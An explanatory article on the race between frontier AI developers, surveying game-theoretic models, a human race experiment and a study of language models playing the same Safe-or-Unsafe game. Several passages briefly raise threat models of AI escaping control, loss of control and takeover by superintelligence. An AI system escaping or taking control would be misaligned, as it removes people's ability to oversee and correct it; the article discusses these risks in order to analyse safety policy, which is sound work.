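# The race between AI developers, and safety plans that rely on AI failing

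## What it means for AI developers to race

The AI race is the competition between companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Frontier developers are the companies that build models at or near the most capable level reached so far. A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether or not its makers meant it to, such as writing software, proving a theorem or breaking into a computer network. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and how well, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. A system can become much more capable without becoming better aligned.

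Alignment work takes researchers, computing power and months of testing, during which a rival may release a stronger model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reports that many people inside AI companies now describe a race that no developer can safely slow alone.

### The developers and what they hope to win

Three companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Meta and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) also compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists all five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, as signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. Observers disagree on how many of the five can still win. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) counts only two contenders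 and describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of new shares at a lower valuation than in the previous sale).

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The gap in technical ability is smaller. The best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it scores as well as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier.

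The most visible prize is money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, scaled up from recent sales to a full year, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's disclosures also show steep growth, with revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.55 billion in the same months of 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*).

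Revenue attracts investment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic has also promised to buy nearly $900 billion worth of computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power makes better AI.

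A leader can also get scarce resources before anyone else does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists hardware, data and research talent. Companies compete for talent so openly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to explain their decision to the rival companies they turned down, Fortune reported in December 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes the power to set industry standards among the rewards of arriving first.

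All of this would be mostly true of a race to build a better phone, but AI can also help build its own next version. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work to build its successors. In this loose sense, it has begun. OpenAI said in September 2026, according to Axios, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* uses the term more strictly, for a capability that AI does not have yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

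A scenario in Gan's paper shows why a short lead might then be worth so much. It runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that, for the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only halfway through when the leader finished. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. But the acceleration that would make the lead valuable would also leave less time for safety work, and Anthropic concedes in its filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

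The stage beyond that point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such AI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Some writers cited in the paper think that whoever builds it first could take over the world. A developer or government that believes even a weak version of this will see coming second as a very bad outcome.

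### When competition becomes a race

Economists call a contest to develop a technology a "race" when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, and Askell and colleagues use the same definition. Such a race becomes a safety problem when finishing first is worth so much that each competitor gains by giving up safety for speed.

Newspapers chasing the same scoop are an everyday example. Suppose two editors have the same story, and checking it properly takes an hour. If both check, each has an even chance of publishing first. If only one checks, the other gets the scoop. So both skip the check, and each still has an even chance, but more errors get into print. Both editors would prefer that both checked, but an editor who goes back to checking alone loses the scoop. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice.

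Askell and colleagues describe the same sequence among AI companies, usually called a race to the bottom. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their safety spending to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems.

Ordinary competition does not have to make products less safe, and often it makes them safer. A restaurant that poisons its guests loses them to the restaurant next door and may also face a lawsuit and a visit from the health inspector, so restaurants compete partly by being clean. Drug companies, like AI developers, are in a hurry to reach the market, yet Grey and Segerie find that racing to the bottom on safety remains rare among them. A regulator must approve each drug before sale, courts award damages afterwards, and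 doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good record. Together these pressures raise the minimum standard of safety a company must meet to do business.

Askell and colleagues argue that all three supports are weaker for AI:

- Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. The developers themselves may not know.
- Liability works only if a court can make the company pay, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could cover.
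- Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country.

Much of the harm might also fall on people who never bought the product, which economists call an externality. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. A company that loses only its own customers and money when things go wrong will tend to spend too little on preventing harm to pedestrians.

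In the AI race the developers also impose this kind of harm on one another. Gan measures the danger with a hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance of a disaster within the year is then 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent. This is slightly under 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. When one developer speeds up in a way that raises the hazard, everyone, including its rivals, shares the added danger, but only that developer gets better odds of winning. A developer that slows down alone lowers its own odds, while most of the added safety goes to others. This is why proposals for pacing, which means holding back the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, so often come with a demand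 for a common rule that limits every developer at once.

None of this proves that AI development is a race in the stronger sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Being first may also be worth less than it seems. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear, and in many markets these advantages outweigh those of being first. Recent history lends this some support, as OpenAI had the larger business for years before Anthropic overtook it in reported revenue. But no developer has reason to relax when the leader can lose its place so quickly, and past sales are weak evidence of what a lead in self-improving AI would be worth.

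A race between AI developers may have no finish line. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no endpoint. Speed is still an advantage in such a race, especially when the companies are close together. A company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

### Companies and states

The race between AI developers is worth distinguishing from the rivalry between the United States and China, which people also call a race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, uses a single definition of competitive dynamics for both developers and "state-like actors". Under that definition, they compete for strategic or economic advantage by rapidly developing and deploying AI, which makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

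An arms race is a contest between states for military strength, driven at least as much by fear as by the hope of gain. Something similar happens on a smaller scale when drivers buy ever heavier cars. A heavy car protects the people inside it but endangers the people in any lighter car it hits, so each purchase gives the neighbours a reason to buy an even heavier one, and everyone pays more without ending up safer. Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma when it occurs between states. What one state does to protect itself makes the others less secure, and they respond in kind.

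Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race between states to carry two dangers familiar from earlier arms races: a rival could pull ahead, and the rivalry could start a war. They also see a danger they consider new, that people could lose control of the AI, whichever state built it. They doubt that both sides are racing, because China does not yet seem to them determined to race to superintelligence.

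The race between US companies and the race between countries differ in who could enforce a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to the same legislature and courts, which could set one rule for both. No such authority exists over the United States and China, so a limit on both would have to be one that each government accepts and can check. The two races also intensify each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Axios, gave competition with China as a reason not to restrain the race at home: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

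### Plans that rely on failure

Whether or not AI developers slow down, they are trying to succeed, and critics of the race ask what will protect people if they succeed. A safety plan relies on failure when it protects people only if the AI, or the effort to build it, falls short of what its builders are trying to achieve. Critics say this leaves people with no plan for what happens if the builders succeed, and their argument doesn't assume that they will. Grey and Segerie point to this kind of gap in a summer 2025 index of AI companies: the companies said they would build AI to match human abilities within the decade, and none scored above a D for its planning against existential risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he believes the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

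A safety plan might rely on developers failing to build advanced AI. Someone who expects progress to stall, because data or energy runs short or current methods reach their limits, may see no need to prepare for superintelligence.

A safety plan might rely on the model's inability to do harm. Developers have formalized this idea as the inability argument, a type of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument claims that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. A developer may also set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are needed. Below the threshold, people's safety depends largely on the model's limited abilities.

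Or the plan might rely on the first dangerous system failing early and visibly. On this view, an AI that escapes control will still be clumsy and do limited damage, but developers and governments will be alarmed enough to stop before anyone builds a system that could do worse.

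## How competition lowers safety in models and experiments

The two newspaper editors knew they were evenly matched, and their only choice was whether to check the story. AI developers can be somewhat careful, often don't know how far ahead or behind they are, and may mind losing to one rival more than to another. Game theorists have built models that add these complications, and researchers have paid people to race each other under similar rules. The modellers assume that haste brings some danger and calculate when competitors will accept more of it. Neither the models nor the experiments measure how dangerous AI is.

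### A single race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, c, is between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. (The paper calls this "capability", but it describes the team, not the AI.) Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

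A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose at first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. This sounds odd, but in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team is then in the same position, chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. To find s, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others stay where they are:

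- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is the chance that it was behind its best rival by less than ε.
- A win is worth s to the team and a loss is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains it es. The expected gain from the cut is εes/µ.
- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Every team has a reason to reduce safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The teams stop when es/µ = 1/n, which gives a safety level of s = µ/(en). (If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.) The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), so it rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e). It falls as µ grows, because differences in skill then decide the race and a team gains little by reducing safety.

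With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 1/2. If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives s = 1 and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if each team knows its own skill x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its skill, so weaker teams take larger risks. The more skilled team still wins. The winner's skill averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. In general, as long as no team reaches complete safety, the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). For two teams with e = 0.5, it is about 0.56.

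In the final case, every team knows everyone's skill. If the leader has safety s and an advantage of Δ over the runner-up, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Two teams with µ = 1 are on average 1/3 apart in skill, which at e = 1 again makes the risk 2/3. At e = 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and stay ahead whenever its advantage is at least 0.5, and the risk is about 0.42.

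The formulas give these risks of disaster for the two worked cases and two others:

| Teams (n) | Maximum skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know the scores. For a team that doesn't know them, a small cut in safety isn't worthwhile, because it is certain to make the AI more dangerous but changes who wins only if the teams are almost level. A runner-up that knows the scores can see exactly how large a cut would put it in front, so the leader has to give up enough safety to make that cut unattractive.

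Knowing everyone's skill can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the case. When teams know only their own skill, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When they know everyone's, the winner is reckless if the top two are close. As µ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. For the same reason, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk, though it usually raises it. When each team knows only its own skill, with e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

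AI companies now release their models and publish test scores, so they know far more about each other than researchers did in 2013. In this model, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping progress secret also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open for much the same reason. Their positions are partly compatible, because a company can be reassured by learning how careful a rival is but alarmed by learning how capable it is.

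How far this applies to real companies depends on a few strong assumptions. There is a single prize, and a losing team gets only whatever value it places on the winner's success. Each team decides only once, so it can't respond when a rival cuts corners, and there is no later race in which its reputation would matter. Safety always slows a team down and never attracts customers. A disaster also hurts every team equally, an assumption that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out.

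Bova and colleagues relax the first of these assumptions. They add a windfall clause, a promise by every company to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of such profits to causes they value as much as their own success. Losing is then half as bad for them, so they make the same choices as they would with an enmity of 0.5. If each knows the other's skill, and µ is 1, the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.42. The effect is smaller if the companies care less about the causes, and it depends on the winner keeping a promise that may by then be hard to enforce.

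### Races that last many rounds

Real developers choose repeatedly and can react to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race between two developers who need W rounds of work to reach a prize B. In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs a little and moves the developer forward one step, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v is greater than 1. Each round also brings in some income, which the two developers split according to their speed. A developer that plays Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is p if it always plays Unsafe and p/2 if it does so half the time.

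Suppose the prize B is worth far more than the income along the way. Two developers who always play Safe finish together after W rounds and share the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two who always play Unsafe finish in W/v rounds and earn v times as much per round, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off playing Safe when v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. If Unsafe is one and a half times as fast, both do better with Safe when p is above 33 percent.

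Even so, they may not play Safe. Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who tend to copy whoever is earning more. Safe play spreads if it earns more than Unsafe play against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe opponents. A Safe player gets half the prize against a Safe opponent and nothing against an Unsafe one. If no setback wipes out the prize, an Unsafe player gets all of it against a Safe opponent and half against an Unsafe one, and gets it v times as fast. Safe play therefore earns more only when p > 1 − 1/(3v), which means p must be above 78 percent at the same speed as before.

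When the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, both developers play Unsafe, even though they would be better off if both played Safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation would help there. Above 78 percent, fear of a setback is enough to keep developers playing Safe without regulation. The dilemma zone is wider with more than two developers, because a single Unsafe player can win the prize from all the others.

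Below 33 percent, Unsafe play is better for both developers, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could then do harm. But they measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out effects on everyone else.

 

The length of the race matters as much as the danger. When the prize is so distant that income along the way is worth more than the prize, Safe play spreads at levels of risk where Unsafe play would prevail in a short race. One strategy that does well in long races starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move. This strategy makes no difference in a short race, because one Unsafe round puts the opponent ahead and leaves too little to gain by retaliating.

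Askell and colleagues make the same point about companies. Competitors who expect to meet many times have a reason to be careful early on, to earn trust and avoid retaliation, so a single-choice model like the one by Armstrong and colleagues may be too pessimistic. But Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress could make the AI race more like a game played only once. Developers who expect AI to speed up its own development have reason to think that few rounds are left.

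Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, change who races against whom in the original simulations, where any player could meet any other. When a few players have many rivals and most have only a few, Unsafe play becomes less common at almost every level of speed and risk. Arranging the players on a regular grid changes little. These simulations had between 100 and 1,024 players, so they fit the wider AI industry better than the handful of frontier developers.

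### The number of competitors

Having fewer companies in the race might make it less dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

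In the model, a company can also expect to gain from building AGI, even allowing for the chance of catastrophe, as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Above that level, companies still race, even though each can expect building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt the companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

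Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on which side of this line the market is on. They make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can do more safety work while also moving faster, and more dangerous when there are many. A government that limits computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few competitors. Applying this to the present AI industry requires knowing which side of the line it is on. That depends on the size of the prize and the chance of catastrophe, which are what people disagree about most.

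Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to go slower, provided its rivals believe it. The rivals then slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. The model offers one explanation for why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. They may want a rule that applies to every company.

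In the models of Armstrong, Han and Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues, more competitors usually mean more danger. This agreement is weaker support than three separate measurements would be, because all three models assume a large prize for coming first and a trade-off between safety and speed. The conclusion may not hold where either assumption is false.

### When competition rewards safety

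Companies need not sacrifice safety for speed where customers, courts and regulators all reward care. Askell and colleagues argue that in the ideal case, companies spend as much on safety as is best for society. A bank choosing between two models might push developers toward that level if it could test which model leaks its customers' data, but it could hardly test whether either would help a stranger attack a power grid.

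They also describe what makes a company more willing to be careful when it isn't sure that its rival will be. It helps if the company trusts the rival, if both gain a lot from being careful together, and if the company loses little by being careful alone. It also helps if the company would gain little by being careless while its rival is careful, and if everyone fears what would happen if both were careless.

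In an example with invented numbers, two careful companies earn 3 each and two careless ones earn 1 each. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its careless rival earns 4. Each company therefore earns 1 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, and no amount of trust will help. Now suppose customers notice when one company is less careful than the other, which costs the less careful one 2. Being careful then pays if a company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If a regulator instead fines every careless company 2, being careful always pays, and trust no longer matters.

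This is why markets with much the same companies can be safe or unsafe. Customers who can tell products apart make it possible for companies to be careful, but each company still has to trust the others to be careful too. A penalty that applies to every company makes that trust unnecessary. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close rivals, because cheating gives them a larger advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder in this case.

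Companies sometimes enforce standards on each other. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, a programme in the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can punish plants that ignore the institute. Companies in both industries could keep competing, but they agreed not to compete on safety.

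### What people do in a simulated race

The models predict what players would do if they calculated their interests or copied those who did well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 real people, out of 471 recruited online. The participants played a version of Han and colleagues' race in pairs, each acting as a company.

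In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

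Only players who finished first, alone or tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in five of nine rounds had a 50 percent chance of a setback.

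The maximum risk greatly affected how much players could expect to earn from choosing Unsafe, but it made much less difference to how often they chose it. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two.

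Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and found no difference. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. It did not. They added the 10 percent group only after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is statistically significant but hard to interpret, since they recruited that group later and from a different mix of countries. (About 69 percent of its members were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent group, although nationality did not itself predict Unsafe play.)

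The two researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players followed their opponents. After an opponent's Unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high as after a Safe move. This held in all the main analyses, but in the type of analysis they had planned in advance it just missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.057. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were really nothing there, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

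The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only after a round in which both had played Safe. The p-value was 0.048 in one analysis and 0.113 in another that differed only in leaving out each player's first move. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The patterns also don't prove cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that came before it.

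A more basic problem is that the experiment had no group without competition. Every participant had a rival and could win the prize only by coming first, and the rules of the competition were the same in all three groups. The experiment therefore shows how people behaved while competing, but not whether competition made them less careful. A group working towards the same prize without a rival would make that comparison possible.

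The experiment also offered a £2 prize, far less than a company worth $2 trillion has at stake. People may gamble more freely with small sums, especially when they don't expect to meet their opponent again. Companies have lawyers, regulators, boards and reputations, and they can talk to each other. For these reasons, the experiment could exaggerate how reckless companies would be. However, it could also understate their recklessness, because its risk was private. A player who took a risk bore the whole loss, and players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Much of the harm from an AI disaster can fall on people outside the company responsible, so the company has less reason to hold back.

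For these reasons, the 56 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often a company would cut corners. The tendency to follow an opponent is more likely to carry over to companies, because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize and often appears in other kinds of repeated games. If it does, seeing one company take a shortcut could make others more likely to take their own, and seeing one show restraint could make them less likely to.

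### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put seven language models in place of the people in the same game, with the same rules and payoffs. The models' behaviour varied widely. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The figure for people was 56 percent.

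Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This is close to the best strategy given the payoffs, and its choices changed much more with the risk than the human players' did. An evolutionary model of the same game also predicts that Unsafe play falls from 99 percent at the lowest risk to 2 percent at the highest.

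Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two small OpenAI models. Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. This is at most weak evidence against the theoretical models in which more competitors mean more danger, because the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players.

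A language model can also make a legal move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The larger models may well do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

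The language models' choices depended most on the description of the executive they were playing. When Pham and colleagues changed that description from very cautious to very willing to take risks, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference.

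## Whether the fear of a shared disaster slows the race

In the experiment with human players, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A disaster with advanced AI could ruin every developer, including the careful ones. Developers keep speeding up even though this shared danger seems to give them a strong reason to slow down. One explanation is that a developer that slows down alone still faces the danger its rivals create. Whether this keeps it racing depends on how likely a disaster is and whether slowing down would change what its rivals do.

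### Arms races and stag hunts

The two newspaper editors were in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each did better by skipping the check, whatever the other did, although both would have preferred that both checked. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and prefers to race only if the other races. (Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other's patience does better to go after a rabbit alone.)

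Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in Time in 2023 that AI may not be an arms race, because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person considers running because he thinks somebody else might run less carefully than he would.

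An earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), puts numbers on the difference. Two players each own 10 units of wealth, and building a powerful weapon or AI costs 1. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10. If both build, neither takes anything. With AI, there is also a chance that building destroys everything both players own, whoever did it. The table shows one player's expected payoff:

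| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | Build | 9 | −1 |
| 50% | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | Build | −1 | −6 |

With no chance of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50 percent chance, the best choice is to do the same as the rival, as in a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the game changes from one to the other at 45 percent. Above 90 percent, building is a mistake even if the rival builds.

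When the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent, fear of it doesn't guarantee restraint, because a player should hold back only if it is sure enough that its rival will too. But the higher the chance of disaster, the less sure the player needs to be. It must be more than 80 percent sure when the chance is 50 percent, but only 13 percent sure when the chance is 80 percent.

These percentages depend on Grace's invented payoffs, in which losing everything is only as bad as winning is good. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. If winning is worth W, a disaster is worth −D, and the chance of disaster is p, then building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is above W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of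 disaster passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

This rule doesn't include how bad it is to come second, so fear of losing can't by itself make an agreement unworkable, though it does make a player less willing to rely on a rival it distrusts. The size of W is also disputable. One reader replied to the post that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously, and a larger W makes racing attractive at higher levels of danger.

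Researchers studying rivalry between states have reached similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest between the United States and China a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice for both sides. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, although both countries may still accelerate.

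Caution can be the better strategy even when a rival is certain to race. In another of Grace's examples, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and an equal chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival works only on speed. A player that works only on safety has no chance of winning, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. Working only on safety is still the player's best choice, because it would rather see a safer rival win than win unsafely itself. This result depends on the player caring about the future as a whole and on the rival using the safety work. Grace doubts that her models are very good, and uses them mainly to show that the case for racing is less obvious than people assume.

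Developers' behaviour can't show whether the race is worth winning or leads to a shared disaster. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines several cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. The fact that they are all racing is not evidence that the horses contain treasure.

### When two companies can respond to each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Unlike players in a two-by-two game, who choose once, the companies can change speed at any time.

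Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for what alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if they advance together.

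Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold, and the companies discount future profits at a rate r. They start level, exactly at the threshold:

- If both pace, they advance at speed g and face no danger. Their profits grow at a rate g(α − β), so each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit.
- If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard makes future profits less certain. Each company is then worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times its current annual profit.

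Pacing is worth more than racing when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth each company gives up by pacing. Below this cutoff, the two companies can't sustain pacing, because either could do better by racing, whatever the other did.

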